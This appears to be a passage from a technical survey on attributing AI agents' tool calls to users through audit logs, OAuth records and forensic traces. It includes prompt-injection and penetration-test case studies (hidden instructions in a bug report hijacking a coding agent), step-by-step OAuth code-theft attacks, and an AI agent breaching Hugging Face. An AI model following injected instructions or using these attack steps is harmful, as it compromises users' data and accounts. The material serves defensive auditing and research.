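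A user's identity can also disappear partway through a chain of calls. *AI Orchestration & Tool Governance*, a practitioner's guide to Databricks, warns that the user's token is lost when one application calls another. Its workaround is to forward the user's email address in a header and query the data with a software account. The second application can log the address, but the platform's audit table will record only the software account.

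Databricks' gateway records each request to an MCP server, including tool listings and tool calls, and the audit table has a response status for each. By default, reading these tables requires two administrator roles. When someone deletes a workspace, Databricks removes that workspace's audit events older than 14 days, so testers should get their copies early.

### GitHub and Google Cloud

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* distinguishes the user from the agent by defining a field for the person who initiated the event, a true-or-false field for whether the actor was an agent, and an identifier for the agent's session. The session identifier is useful for joins because it links the event to a specific agent run, whereas several runs might share a token. Enterprise owners can view these events for 180 days.

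Some GitHub events also include details about the token. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for a token identifier, a hash of the token, its scopes and a request identifier. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the scopes and the agent marker for the same event, so a tester can sometimes get both from one entry. GitHub defines the action field as the action that the agent performed, so attempts that GitHub refused may not appear in the log.

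GitHub was also previewing a stream of requests to its Copilot service and the responses, with bodies of up to 1 MB. Unusually, this puts conversation text in a service-side log, which could help in investigating a suspected prompt injection. The listed fields include the user and a request identifier, but not the agent's session.

Google Cloud runs MCP servers for its own services. Its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* puts calls to these servers under Data Access logs, which are off by default for MCP because of their size. Customers have to enable them for the MCP service specifically. Google's audit format has fields for the authenticated caller, delegation through service accounts and OAuth information, but Google Cloud sometimes redacts the caller's email address for privacy.

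The table compares the four platforms whose documented fields cover most of these questions.

| Platform | User | Agent | Scopes or roles | Allowed calls and refusals | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra and Graph | UserPrincipalName or UserId | AppId, with agentType in the sign-in log | Both, in the Graph log | Both, by status code | Sign-in and audit logs, yes; the Graph log needs an export set up |
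| AWS AgentCore Gateway | The token's subject, if it is a person | No separate field | Scopes | Both, with refusals inside the response | No |
| Databricks | user_identity, if the agent uses the user's identity | acting_resource, for an application acting for a user | No separate column | Both, by response status | Yes for gateway requests, but only administrators can read them |
| GitHub | user | actor_is_agent and agent_session_id | Scopes, on some events | Completed actions | Yes, viewable for 180 days |

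These logs generally record an allowed call simply as one that succeeded. The fields in the table don't identify the rule that permitted the call, so success, like an OK status in a trace, doesn't prove that any check ran.

### Joining the records of Dana's deletion

To join two log entries is to establish that they describe the same call. Suppose the company has all four logs and the agent's tool server uses the shared account at the database. The entries might be:

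```text
agent trace           10:14:31  trace=7f2c  tool=delete_customer
gateway               10:14:31  trace=7f2c  token=a81f  request=r-552  allow
authorization server  10:12:04  token=a81f  user=dana  agent=support-agent
database              10:14:32  request=r-552  account=support-shared
                                delete 12345  success
```

A tester can start with the missing customer and work backwards:

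1. The request identifier r-552 connects the deletion in the database to a call at the gateway. This step matters most, because the credential changes here and the shared account's own token would lead nowhere.
2. The token identifier a81f connects the gateway's entry to the authorization server's, which names Dana and the agent.
3. The trace identifier 7f2c connects the gateway's entry to the agent's run, where the tester can look for Dana's request and anything else the agent had read.
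4. The times serve as a check. A deletion that came before its own tool call would suggest a wrong match or a wrong clock.

The joined entries supply four of the six facts in the test for a classic confused deputy: the initiating user, the credential's holder, the operation with its target, and the outcome. The other two, the permissions that Dana and the shared account each had at 10:14:32, have to come from a dated history of roles.

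Real platforms support only some of these steps. AWS's sample entry has a token identifier and downstream request identifiers but no trace identifier. The tester therefore needs the token identifier in the agent's trace, but OpenTelemetry has no standard field for it. Databricks' *Unified trace table schema reference* lists a trace identifier for the separate table of gateway traces, while the audit table has a request identifier. In Microsoft's logs, the calling program supplies the request identifier that connects Exchange to Graph, so a developer can make the join much easier by having the agent's runtime log it too.

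#### Forty people on one shared account

Suppose the tool server doesn't pass on the request identifier, and 40 people used the agent in the same minute. The database entry has the shared account, the customer number and a time. The account's token identifier doesn't distinguish between users because all their calls use the same token. If the tool server renews the token once an hour, the identifier only narrows the search to everyone who used the agent during that hour.

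All 40 people are therefore candidates, though precise clocks can reduce the number. If each person made one call at a random moment in that minute, and the tester can match times to within two seconds either way, an average of 2.6 other calls will fall in the same window as Dana's. The chance that hers is the only one is about 7%. Matching times to within a tenth of a second raises the chance to about 88%, but queues and retries between the tool server and the database will often make that precision impossible.

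The agent's traces are a better filter. Perhaps only three of the 40 runs contain a call to the delete tool. If the runtime also recorded the arguments, matching the customer number will usually narrow those three to one.

The tester may not have to identify the person. If none of the three people was allowed to delete records, the user lacked permission whoever it was, and the tester can report the finding without naming anyone. This works only if nothing else uses the shared account and the three traces cover every delete call. If one of the three was a supervisor, the tester can't determine whether the user had permission.

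#### A job that runs overnight

A background job breaks the join differently. Suppose Dana makes her request at 16:50, and the agent adds the deletion to a queue that a scheduled job processes at 02:00. The job uses its own credential and may start a new trace, and Dana's token may have expired hours earlier. A search around the time of the deletion would find no users, and anyone who added work to the queue since the previous run could have requested it.

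Platform logs alone won't fill this gap. *Identity Patterns for AI Applications*, a guide to Databricks, notes that the platform's audit logs list scheduled jobs under a service principal, without an individual user. The company can preserve the link by storing Dana's identifier and the original trace identifier with each queued item, and having the job log both when it carries out the deletion.

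### The IETF draft on auditing agents

Each platform in the table has its own names for the user, the agent and the token, so a company whose agent calls several of them has to work out for itself how to match their records. Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a common architecture in an Internet-Draft in May 2026. The user's software, the agent and the service would each write their own records, and every request would carry a shared context so that an auditor could connect the records afterwards.

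The draft has four kinds of record. An interaction record covers prompts, replies and approvals. An action record covers a call at the point where it takes effect. A delegation record covers who gave authority to whom, with what scope and until when. An authorization transition record covers how permissions changed and what caused the change, such as a user's approval adding calendar.write to an existing calendar.read permission.

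The last kind is the most useful addition to what platforms log now. An auditor who had every grant, approval, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry in order could reconstruct the authority in force at any moment in a run, which would answer most questions about stale permissions. The draft's example covers scopes but not job roles, so the auditor could tell Dana's two runs apart only if the company also recorded changes to her role.

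Kuehlewind and Birkholz give sample records, with field names that they describe as placeholders. Adapted to Dana's deletion and shortened, the action record would be:

```json
{
  "type": "action",
  "trace_id": "7f2c",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "target": "customer-database",
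    "operation": "delete_record"
  },
  "authorization": { "scope": ["support-tools"] }
}
```

The record names the user and the agent, and parent_id points to the interaction that led to the action, which would eliminate most of the work of the join. But the sample has no fields for the customer number, the shared account, the result of a permission check or the outcome, several of which existing service logs often contain. After a prompt injection, parent_id would presumably still point to Dana's request rather than the email that caused the call.

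The draft is also inconsistent about who the subject of a token is. Its text makes the human user the subject of any token issued for the run, as in ordinary token exchange, but its sample token makes the agent the subject and names the user only in a list kept for auditing. With the sample token, a database that looked up permissions by subject would apply the agent's permissions instead of Dana's.

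#### Protection against false records

The draft treats the agent as untrusted, so it keeps audit records in a store logically separate from the agent and checks the agent's records against the service's. Two optional mechanisms add protection, although, as with signatures, neither guarantees that a record is accurate. Attestation ties a record to evidence about the software that produced it. A transparency log is append-only and gives a receipt for each entry, so nobody can plausibly deny later that the record existed.

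Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all its parts conspire. The first problem matters more to a tester. In Dana's case, the database's log entry is the only direct evidence of the deletion.

The shared context is also a privacy risk. An outside service that receives it can learn who took part earlier in the task and roughly how large the task was, and can follow the same user across services by comparing identifiers. The draft suggests replacing the chain of names with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the company, and keeping the key to that identifier inside the company. It also suggests putting only hashes of conversations in the transparency log, although even a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

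#### The declined IETF session

In the same month, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject in the request *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Engineers use such sessions to discuss whether a problem needs a new working group. Kühlewind filed three versions of the request between 22 and 28 May. Its status in the IETF's tracker changed from "Proposed" to "Declined" on 6 July 2026, with no reason listed in the entry.

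Because of the refusal, the proposal didn't get the hearing that could have led to a working group of its own. The refusal wasn't a technical verdict on the draft, and anyone may still revise and resubmit it. The first version had only informational status and an expiry date of 19 November 2026, so for now testers can use its record types only as a checklist.

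## Measurements of authentication and caller identity in deployed tool servers

A tool server can log a verified user only if it authenticates callers. In 2026 several research groups measured how often tool servers do this, either by scanning MCP servers on the public internet or by analysing published source code. With one partial exception, the studies covered authentication and permission checks but not log contents. Their figures therefore put an upper bound on the share of servers that log a verified user, and the actual share could be lower.

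### How 7,973 public servers authenticate callers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest scan of live servers. The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected services, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

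| Authentication | Servers | Share | Verified identity available to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% | None |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | Whoever holds the key, which may be one person or everyone |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Usually the token's subject and client |

The last column follows from how each method works and is not part of the measurement.

If Dana's agent called a delete tool on a server with no authentication, the server would have no verified user to log. A blank user field would result from the server's design, so better logging wouldn't fill it. The server could record a network address or a name the caller put in the request, but that name would be as easy to fake as one in Baggage.

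The same gap remains when the whole support team shares one static key, because the server can verify only that the caller has the key. If each employee has a separate key, the operator can use its list of keys to connect a call to Dana. Zhou and colleagues did not count how many of the 2,312 servers use a shared key, so the share of servers without a verified user could be anywhere from 40.55% to 69.55%, even if every OAuth server identifies its users.

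A tester should therefore find out how a server authenticates callers before drawing conclusions from an empty field. If the server uses OAuth, the token may well have included the user's name, and the authorization server's log may still have it. A server with no authentication has no such log, and the missing authentication may be the finding to report.

How serious that finding is depends on what the server can reach. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One server exposed a company's customer database that was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. An outsider's query to that server would meet Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy, and a tester could report it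 without identifying the outsider, because no outsider was entitled to the records.

These percentages describe servers that search engines can find. They mostly exclude servers behind company firewalls, where an agent like Dana's would probably connect. The scan also counted each combination of network address and port as a separate server, so a provider running many copies of one service has more weight in the totals. The effect could be large, because when the researchers examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant.

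### Why only 119 servers were tested in depth

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers implement OAuth. They could only test servers where their own client could register automatically and complete a sign-in, which ruled out most of the sample.

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 | 2,428 |
| No advertised automatic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
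| Redundant copies | 387 | 731 |
| No authentication required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Could not be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Answered the sign-in request without any user action | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 servers that the researchers couldn't test, 316 were behind strict enterprise access controls, 207 had connection or execution failures, and 50 advertised automatic registration but didn't support it.

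All 119 remaining servers had at least one flaw. This result can't be generalized to the other 7,854 live servers because the 119, which make up 1.5% of live servers and 4.9% of those with OAuth, are not a random sample. Servers had to support automatic registration to be selected, and the most common flaw is in automatic registration, so the sample overrepresents that flaw. The excluded enterprise servers may also be better defended than the rest. Servers without OAuth can't have OAuth flaws, although they may well have worse problems. Zhou and colleagues apply the percentages only to the 119.

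A server also counts as flawed if it fails any one of nine tests, and few OAuth systems of any kind would pass them all. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a testing tool called OAuch and found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

### What the tests found

The researchers used Visual Studio Code's Copilot as the MCP client and captured its traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for testing web applications. Their detection software worked with three levels of evidence:

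- Passive evidence comes from the captured sign-in traffic alone. For example, the software can see that a required security value is missing or predictable.
- Active evidence comes from sending an altered request and observing whether the server accepts it. The software might register a false return address or present a code that should no longer work, and a researcher then confirms the result.
- User-interface evidence comes from a person who opens a test link in a browser and checks what the consent page displays.

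The software raised 379 alerts, and manual checks confirmed 325 of them, a precision of 85.75%. The published total excludes the false alerts, so the precision matters mainly to anyone running the software without manual checks. Precision also varies by flaw, and 7 of the 19 alerts for one of the two delegated-authorization flaws were false. The published counts for the nine flaws add up to 335, not 325, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

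A confirmed flaw means the server accepted a dangerous request or omitted a protection. The researchers stopped before taking over any real account and tested complete attacks only in controlled environments.

| Category | Servers affected, of 119 | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic client registration | 115 (96.6%) | An anonymous application can register any return address |
| Clients that cannot keep a secret | 102 (85.7%) | The server doesn't insist on a one-time secret during sign-in, or the consent page hides the return address |
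| Common OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | The server sends the result to an unregistered address |
| Delegated authorization | 18 (15.1%) | Protection is lost between the tool server and an outside service |

The registration flaw makes OAuth logs weaker evidence of who made a call. An attacker registers an application with a return address they control and persuades Dana to open a link. When she approves the request, the authorization server sends a short-lived authorization code to that address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token. The token is genuine and names Dana, so the tool server would record her as the user for every call the attacker makes. The client ID would be that of the attacker's application, so it is the field to check first.

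#### Flaws in delegated authorization

Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to an outside service, such as an online workspace, as OAuth clients. Zhou and colleagues call this delegated authorization, which differs from delegation under token exchange. The study did not measure whether any token named an agent.

Each of the two connections has its own sign-in to protect. The usual protection is Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), in which the client creates a one-time secret at the start of the sign-in and must present it when exchanging the authorization code for a token. A stolen code is useless without the secret. In 12 servers, the connection between the agent's client and the tool server used PKCE but the one between the tool server and the outside service did not, and the user would have no way to notice.

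The other flaw affected seven servers. While the user is away at the outside service's approval page, the tool server has to keep track of where to send the result afterwards. 40 of the 81 servers wrote this return address into a value called state, which travels through the user's browser and comes back with the approval. On one server that managed database projects, an attack could run as follows:

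1. The attacker starts an ordinary sign-in and copies the link to the outside service.
2. The attacker decodes the state value, replaces the return address and encodes it again.
3. The victim opens the altered link and approves access on the outside service's genuine page.
4. The outside service returns the approval to the genuine tool server, which reads the altered address and forwards the authorization code to the attacker.

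Of the 40 tool servers that nested a return address in the state value, seven accepted an altered address. A server can prevent this by storing the return address on its side and putting only a random reference in the state value.

As in the OAuth proxy attack, the outside service's log would probably look normal. The address that received the code could appear only in the tool server's log or the victim's browser history.

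All nine tests concern how a client gets a token. None examines whether the server checks the user's permissions when a tool runs, so they wouldn't detect the failure in Dana's case, where a valid call used a shared account.

### Servers that reuse one caller's authorization for another

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after sign-in. In the paper, caller identity confusion means that a tool server obtains authorization once and then uses it for later calls, whoever sends them.

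Suppose Dana's supervisor signs the tool server in to the customer database in the morning, and the server keeps the resulting token in memory. In the afternoon Dana's agent calls the delete tool, and the server uses the supervisor's token. The deletion succeeds, and the database logs it under the supervisor's name. This is harder to investigate than a deletion logged under a shared service account, because the log contains the name of a real employee who didn't make the request. A tester who sees a service account can at least tell that the user is unknown.

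Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 open-source MCP server projects, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traces each path from where a tool call enters the code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check along the path. If a check's effect is unclear from the code, the software runs the server locally and calls the tool to see whether the call succeeds.

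It classed 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, as insecure. The category counts also include 2,554 secure projects, which leaves 737 with neither label. Excluding those 737, the insecure share is 52.7%.

The insecure projects fall into three classes, and some projects are in more than one:

| Class | Projects | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization | 1,279 | Tools run without any check |
| Cached authorization | 242 | The server checks once, stores the result and reuses it |
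| Runtime authorization | 1,639 | The server checks during operation, but relies on state in memory or on partial checks |

Cached authorization, the clearest case of caller identity confusion, is the smallest class. According to the abstract, most servers rely on persistent authorization, but the cached and runtime classes together make up at most 31% of the projects. In many of the other projects, the server has no authorization, so caller identity confusion does not apply.

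The 46.4% is also a share of code, not of running services. A project that one developer runs on a laptop has only one caller, so reusing that person's authorization does little harm. The attack works only if a legitimate user has already authorized the server and somebody else can reach it. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many deployments meet both conditions. They separately checked 87 popular projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That test was much narrower, but it gives some idea of the gap between an insecure pattern and a serious exploit.

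Some of their examples closely resemble the shared account in Dana's case. Certain servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data sign in once with a powerful credential and use it for every later call, including calls from an attacker.

They propose creating a separate session for each connection and tying it to the caller. In the sample code, however, the server compares a stored client ID with an unverified name that the caller supplies. Even if the name were verified, the session would identify a program rather than a person.

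### Other scans and source-code audits

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a smaller scan, run by an independent researcher in July 2026, that also called the servers' tools. The scan confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. The paper in one place describes these servers as unauthenticated, but many used static tokens or API keys. Only one run separately counted servers that exposed tools without requiring any credential, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%).

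That is well below the 40.55% in the larger scan, but the two studies found their servers through different sources and used different definitions, so the gap isn't evidence of improvement. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the opening probes, which probably inflates the share without OAuth.

Of the 464 servers the scan confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Many were probably temporary deployments, and their logs may have disappeared with them. A tester who needs a tool server's log should therefore request it on the day of the test.

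An authorization decision record can also be missing because of how the agent's runtime is designed. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the source code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed before running it.

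On a default LangChain runtime, Dana's deletion would go ahead if the delete tool exists and the customer number has the right format. The runtime doesn't check whether Dana is allowed to act on customer 12345, so it has no authorization decision to log. Developers can add this check, and the tool server or the database may have its own. The audit covers the defaults in particular versions of three toolkits and doesn't measure how many developers keep them.

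#### What source-code analysis misses

Neither scans nor code analysis can easily count missing per-user checks. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), rule-based analysis is good at finding flaws with a recognisable code pattern, such as a request handler with no authentication check. It is less effective when the flaw depends on who the user is or who owns the record, because the vulnerable code may look identical to correct code.

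A tool server that lets any signed-in employee delete any customer record has a flaw in Dana's company, but not in a company whose rules allow all employees to do this. Those rules aren't in the code, so published counts of authorization flaws probably miss many cases like hers.

A count of shared credentials would have the opposite problem, because it would include automated jobs that properly use a service account. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) points out that one company server may have to serve both these jobs and signed-in users. None of these studies measures how often agents use one account for all their users. A useful figure would have to separate automated jobs from signed-in users' requests.

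### Studies of log contents

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring log contents. It analysed the source code of 10,655 MCP servers for statements that print or log sensitive values. It found that 1,110 servers, about 10%, have code that writes secrets such as tokens and passwords in plain text, and 628 have code that does the same with personal data such as email addresses. Of 200 flagged servers checked by hand, 192 had a real leak. The paper also reports no missed leaks, but the check could not have found any because it included only flagged servers.

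These figures describe what the code can log, not what operators' saved logs contain. For example, one server logs its whole authentication header, including the token, but only when debug logging is on. The study did not examine whether a logged email address belongs to the caller or to a customer, or look for scopes or permission decisions.

If the tool server in Dana's company has logged her token, someone may have copied it from the log, so later entries under her name are weaker evidence that she or her agent made the calls. A tester should search the logs for raw tokens before treating a token's subject as the user, and should report any live token immediately.

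Research on agent logging has begun to treat permissions as a separate subject. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sets out ten criteria for comparing logging methods, including permission information. A method meets this criterion only if it records the permissions, scopes or constraints that determine whether an action is allowed. Recording the agent's identity is not enough, just as Dana's name was not enough to tell her two runs apart. The review compares methods from research papers, so it doesn't measure how many deployed tool servers log a user's permissions.

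## Penetration tests and forensic investigations of agent systems

Scans and source-code studies count servers with weak authentication or missing checks. Penetration testers and forensic investigators instead start from one action and try to establish whose authority made it possible. Testers know who asked for the action because they caused it themselves, but investigators arrive after an incident and have only the records.

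### Two proprietary agents tested in 2025

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary products. The first product was an agent that fixed bugs in code on GitHub. When the owner of a repository (a project's collection of code) tagged a bug report, the agent copied the repository, read the report and its comments, and proposed a fix. The testers had the agent's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the service to attack.

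The testers examined what a contributor could do. Contributors may read the code and open bug reports but may not change anything. A contributor could hide instructions in a report so the owner wouldn't see them on the page, and the agent followed them once the owner tagged the report. The filter on the agent's commands also allowed some that can start other programs, so the contributor could run code on the company's servers. From there the testers reached cloud storage containing copies of other repositories that used the agent.

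The contributor wrote the instruction, the owner started the task, and the hosting environment supplied the access. Checking the owner's permissions would probably have stopped the agent from reading other people's repositories, but it would not have stopped the agent from proposing a harmful change to the owner's code, because the owner is allowed to change that code. Better identity records would therefore help with the first finding but not the second.

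The developers took a much looser view of authorization, telling the testers that an owner who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Under that rule, nothing the agent did could count as unauthorized, and the tag would look like an approval in the records. But an owner who can't see the hidden text doesn't know what the approval covers, and owners have no right to approve access to somebody else's repository.

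The company's monitoring system didn't flag the agent's malicious actions because they came from trusted internal services rather than an outside address. The agent software also didn't always log the model's reasoning, the actions it chose and the results it received. Ordinary system logs could show that a command had run, but probably not which text had led the agent to run it. The testers could manage without this record because they had written the text, but anyone investigating a real attack would need it.

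The second product let customers build their own chatbots. The testers, acting as customers, could run any code on the servers behind it. They also found that files stayed in storage after a session ended, so a later user might find an earlier user's files. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't report reading another customer's data. A tester would have to establish who owned the files before reporting actual cross-user access. One way to run code was through a debugging page for custom tools, which bypassed the model, so a trace of the model's decisions probably wouldn't record it.

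### Exercises and real disclosures in the Otto Support series

*Otto Support* is a 2026 series of articles by the security company Bishop Fox about a deliberately vulnerable help-desk application it built for training. The articles mix exercises on this application with summaries of real flaws, so a tester who cites them has to distinguish the two.

| Article | Training exercise | Real cases it summarises |
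|---|---|---|
| Testing MCP servers | An ordinary user deletes another user's ticket | None |
| Confused deputy | An ordinary user alters other customers' tickets and obtains a support agent's role | Four attacks on AI assistants between 2024 and 2026 |
| Token passthrough | A service accepts a token without checking its audience | Flaws in three products: mcp-atlassian, MarkItDown and OpenClaw |

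The first exercise closely resembles Dana's deletion. The tester created an account without special privileges and confirmed that it couldn't read or edit other users' tickets. The tester then called the delete tool without going through a language model, using the number of another user's ticket. The server deleted the ticket and returned its title, which the account had no right to read.

The tester had no server logs but didn't need them, because the tester's own account made the call and the server's reply gave the operation, the ticket and the outcome. No agent took part, so the finding is a privilege escalation through a missing check in the tool server. In a real company, the tester would also have to find the rule on deletions. An account that can't read or edit other people's tickets almost certainly shouldn't delete them, but the refused reads and edits don't prove that a rule against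 deletion exists.

In the article on confused deputies, Bishop Fox warns that an agent can carry out an attacker's instructions "with the user's name on every audit log entry". That is accurate unless the agent uses a shared account. A log can also become misleading partway through an attack. In the exercise, the tester finds exposed keys and uses them to obtain a support agent's role. After that, a log of roles would show a support agent, although nobody had assigned the tester that role.

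The four real cases include EchoLeak, in which a crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to retrieve and leak confidential information. Bishop Fox describes each case in a sentence or two, without logs, and at least one summary is unreliable. Bishop Fox says an agent in the August 2024 ConfusedPilot case obtained data through MCP, but Anthropic didn't release MCP until November 2024. The original disclosures are better sources for a tester to cite.

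The three real flaws in the article on token passthrough are all server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. They are evidence that widely used MCP software has serious flaws, but not that it forwards tokens. They also affect identity. According to Bishop Fox, the mcp-atlassian server had more than 4 million downloads and required no authentication by default, so by default it had no verified caller to log. MarkItDown, when running on an Amazon server, could give an attacker the credentials of that server's role, and Amazon's logs would then attribute the attacker's calls to the role.

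Bishop Fox recommends replacing passthrough with either the tool server's own service credential or a new token that the server gets in exchange for the caller's. Both stop the server from forwarding the caller's token, but only the new token can still identify Dana.

### OAuth connections that mix up users and agents

Some platforms handle OAuth for agents that other companies build, using a token manager to obtain and store the tokens. The manager stores each token under a connection, a record that ties together one tool, one agent and one user. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, examined how these managers decide which token belongs to whom and found that attackers could get a token or an approval into the wrong connection.

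Suppose an attacker asks an agent to connect to a file store and receives a link for approving access. The attacker sends the link to Dana, who approves. The token manager then saves Dana's token under the attacker's connection, and the attacker can use the agent to read her files. The attack works if no component checks that the same person started and finished the approval.

Luo and colleagues found 16 vulnerable instances of four attacks:

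| Attack | Instances | What the service's log would probably show | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim's token goes into an attacker's connection | 5 | The victim, through a known client | The attacker who controls the connection |
| The manager sends an authorization code to an address the attacker chose | 2 | The victim, through a known client | The address that received the code |
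| Approval for one agent also covers an attacker's agent | 3 | The victim and a client ID that many agents share | Which agent made the call |
| An authorization code for one agent's tool goes to an attacker's agent | 6 | The victim, signing in normally | The attacker who used the code |

The last two columns are inferred from how the attacks work, because the researchers didn't examine any logs. The third attack resembles the confused deputy attack on OAuth proxies. The defence is to register a separate client ID for each agent, which would also make the agents distinguishable in the service's log.

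The fourth attack affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The victim's agent accepted only users from the victim's organisation, so the attacker couldn't sign in directly. After the victim clicked one link, the attacker received the authorization code and signed in as the victim. An investigator with only the agent's sign-in records would see a permitted user.

The vendors' repairs are good evidence that the disclosed flaws were real. By the time of the talk, they had fixed eight of the 16 instances and were working on a ninth. The other seven were still open.

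The fix for the first attack also creates the missing evidence. After the user approves access, the token manager sends the browser back to the agent's own service, which reports who is signed in. The manager compares that person with the one who started the process. If it logs both identities, an investigator can detect a mismatch without knowing anything about the attack. Chat applications such as Slack make this check harder because a browser can't easily return to a conversation with an agent, so some agents ask the user to copy a PIN instead.

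### Tracing actions on an OpenClaw machine

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Eykholt and colleagues note that it typically runs with the same privileges as that user, so the computer's ordinary logs may not show which of them took an action. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw's own files for better evidence. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a Linux virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to find what had changed.

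The richest source was the session transcript, a file with the conversation and the agent's tool calls. If Dana sent her request to tidy up through Telegram, an investigator could follow it through the file:

1. Her message has a header with her Telegram name, her numeric ID and the time. Some other channels don't add such a header.
2. The model's reply may include its reasoning, or a summary of it.
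3. The tool call has the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier.
4. The result repeats that identifier and includes the output, the time and whether an error occurred.

Each entry also includes the identifier of the previous entry, so the order doesn't depend on timestamps. OpenClaw renames a deleted transcript instead of erasing it, so an investigator may still be able to read it.

#### Actions without a user's message

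OpenClaw keeps a run history for every scheduled job. If an action matches an entry in that history and no user had just sent a message, a scheduled job probably triggered it. Some jobs run inside the main conversation and others in their own sessions, so the investigator has to search both.

The history may not cover everything the agent does later. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could create a scheduled job or change a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context the model received. An investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs would miss a reminder in that file.

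When the main agent delegates work, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a user's message. An investigator who read only that transcript could make the more serious mistake of attributing the agent's decision to Dana. The main agent's transcript and the session index contain links that show the task came from the main agent, and these links often remain even after OpenClaw has removed the subagent from its list of runs.

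#### When the origin is indeterminate

Gruber and Hilgert propose four categories for an action's origin: the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the origin is indeterminate. Dana's request to tidy up would put the deletion in the second category if the transcript survives and no other text prompted the call.

Several gaps can leave an investigator with the fourth:

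- OpenClaw deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old when its logger starts. These logs contain a second record of tool calls, and a call that is in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript.
- It doesn't save the complete text that the model received before each decision, and memory files may have changed since.
- It doesn't explicitly log which capabilities the agent had. Backups of the settings file allow an approximate reconstruction.
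- Many model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out what actually influenced the model.

The category lets an investigator report a definite action without inventing a cause for it. The study doesn't count how many actions would fall into each category, so it doesn't show how often the origin stays unknown.

Even a complete transcript isn't enough to determine whether the agent was a confused deputy. It can connect Dana's message to the deletion, but the files the study lists don't include her permissions in the customer database. The results also apply to one version of one program, on a disk to which the investigators had full access. Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework in which investigators recovered no structured records of tool calls or delegation.

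### When two companies hold the evidence

A service harmed by someone else's agent doesn't have that agent's disk to examine. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split when the agent uses a vendor-hosted model. The affected service has the agent's actions, its network traffic and the accounts it used there. The model vendor has the prompts, the replies, the session and the customer account that made the requests. The service's records don't identify the vendor session, and the vendor can't observe what the agent did elsewhere.

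In July 2026, an AI agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a forensic log contained more than 17,000 events, but Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agent had caused them. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was running one of its models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in an internal evaluation, and Chocron and colleagues point out that the agent's owner became known only when the two investigations connected. More logging at Hugging Face alone would probably not have identified the owner.

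The proposed solution is to place a marker where the agent will read it. An authorized investigator might put an invented reference code in a support message and record when the agent reads it. The vendor then searches its logs from around that time for the code and finds the session and account. If the agent's operator might rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, the investigator can instead use a combination of features that survive rewriting, such as a topic and a tone. The plain codes worked almost perfectly in experiments where the operator wasn't trying to evade them.

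The method requires an honest vendor that keeps logs, and it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model privately. If Dana's company has a single account with the model vendor, a match identifies the company and the session, but not Dana. The company's own records would have to connect the session to her, and none of this evidence would show whether she was allowed to delete customer 12345.

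### Stolen tokens that looked like ordinary integrations

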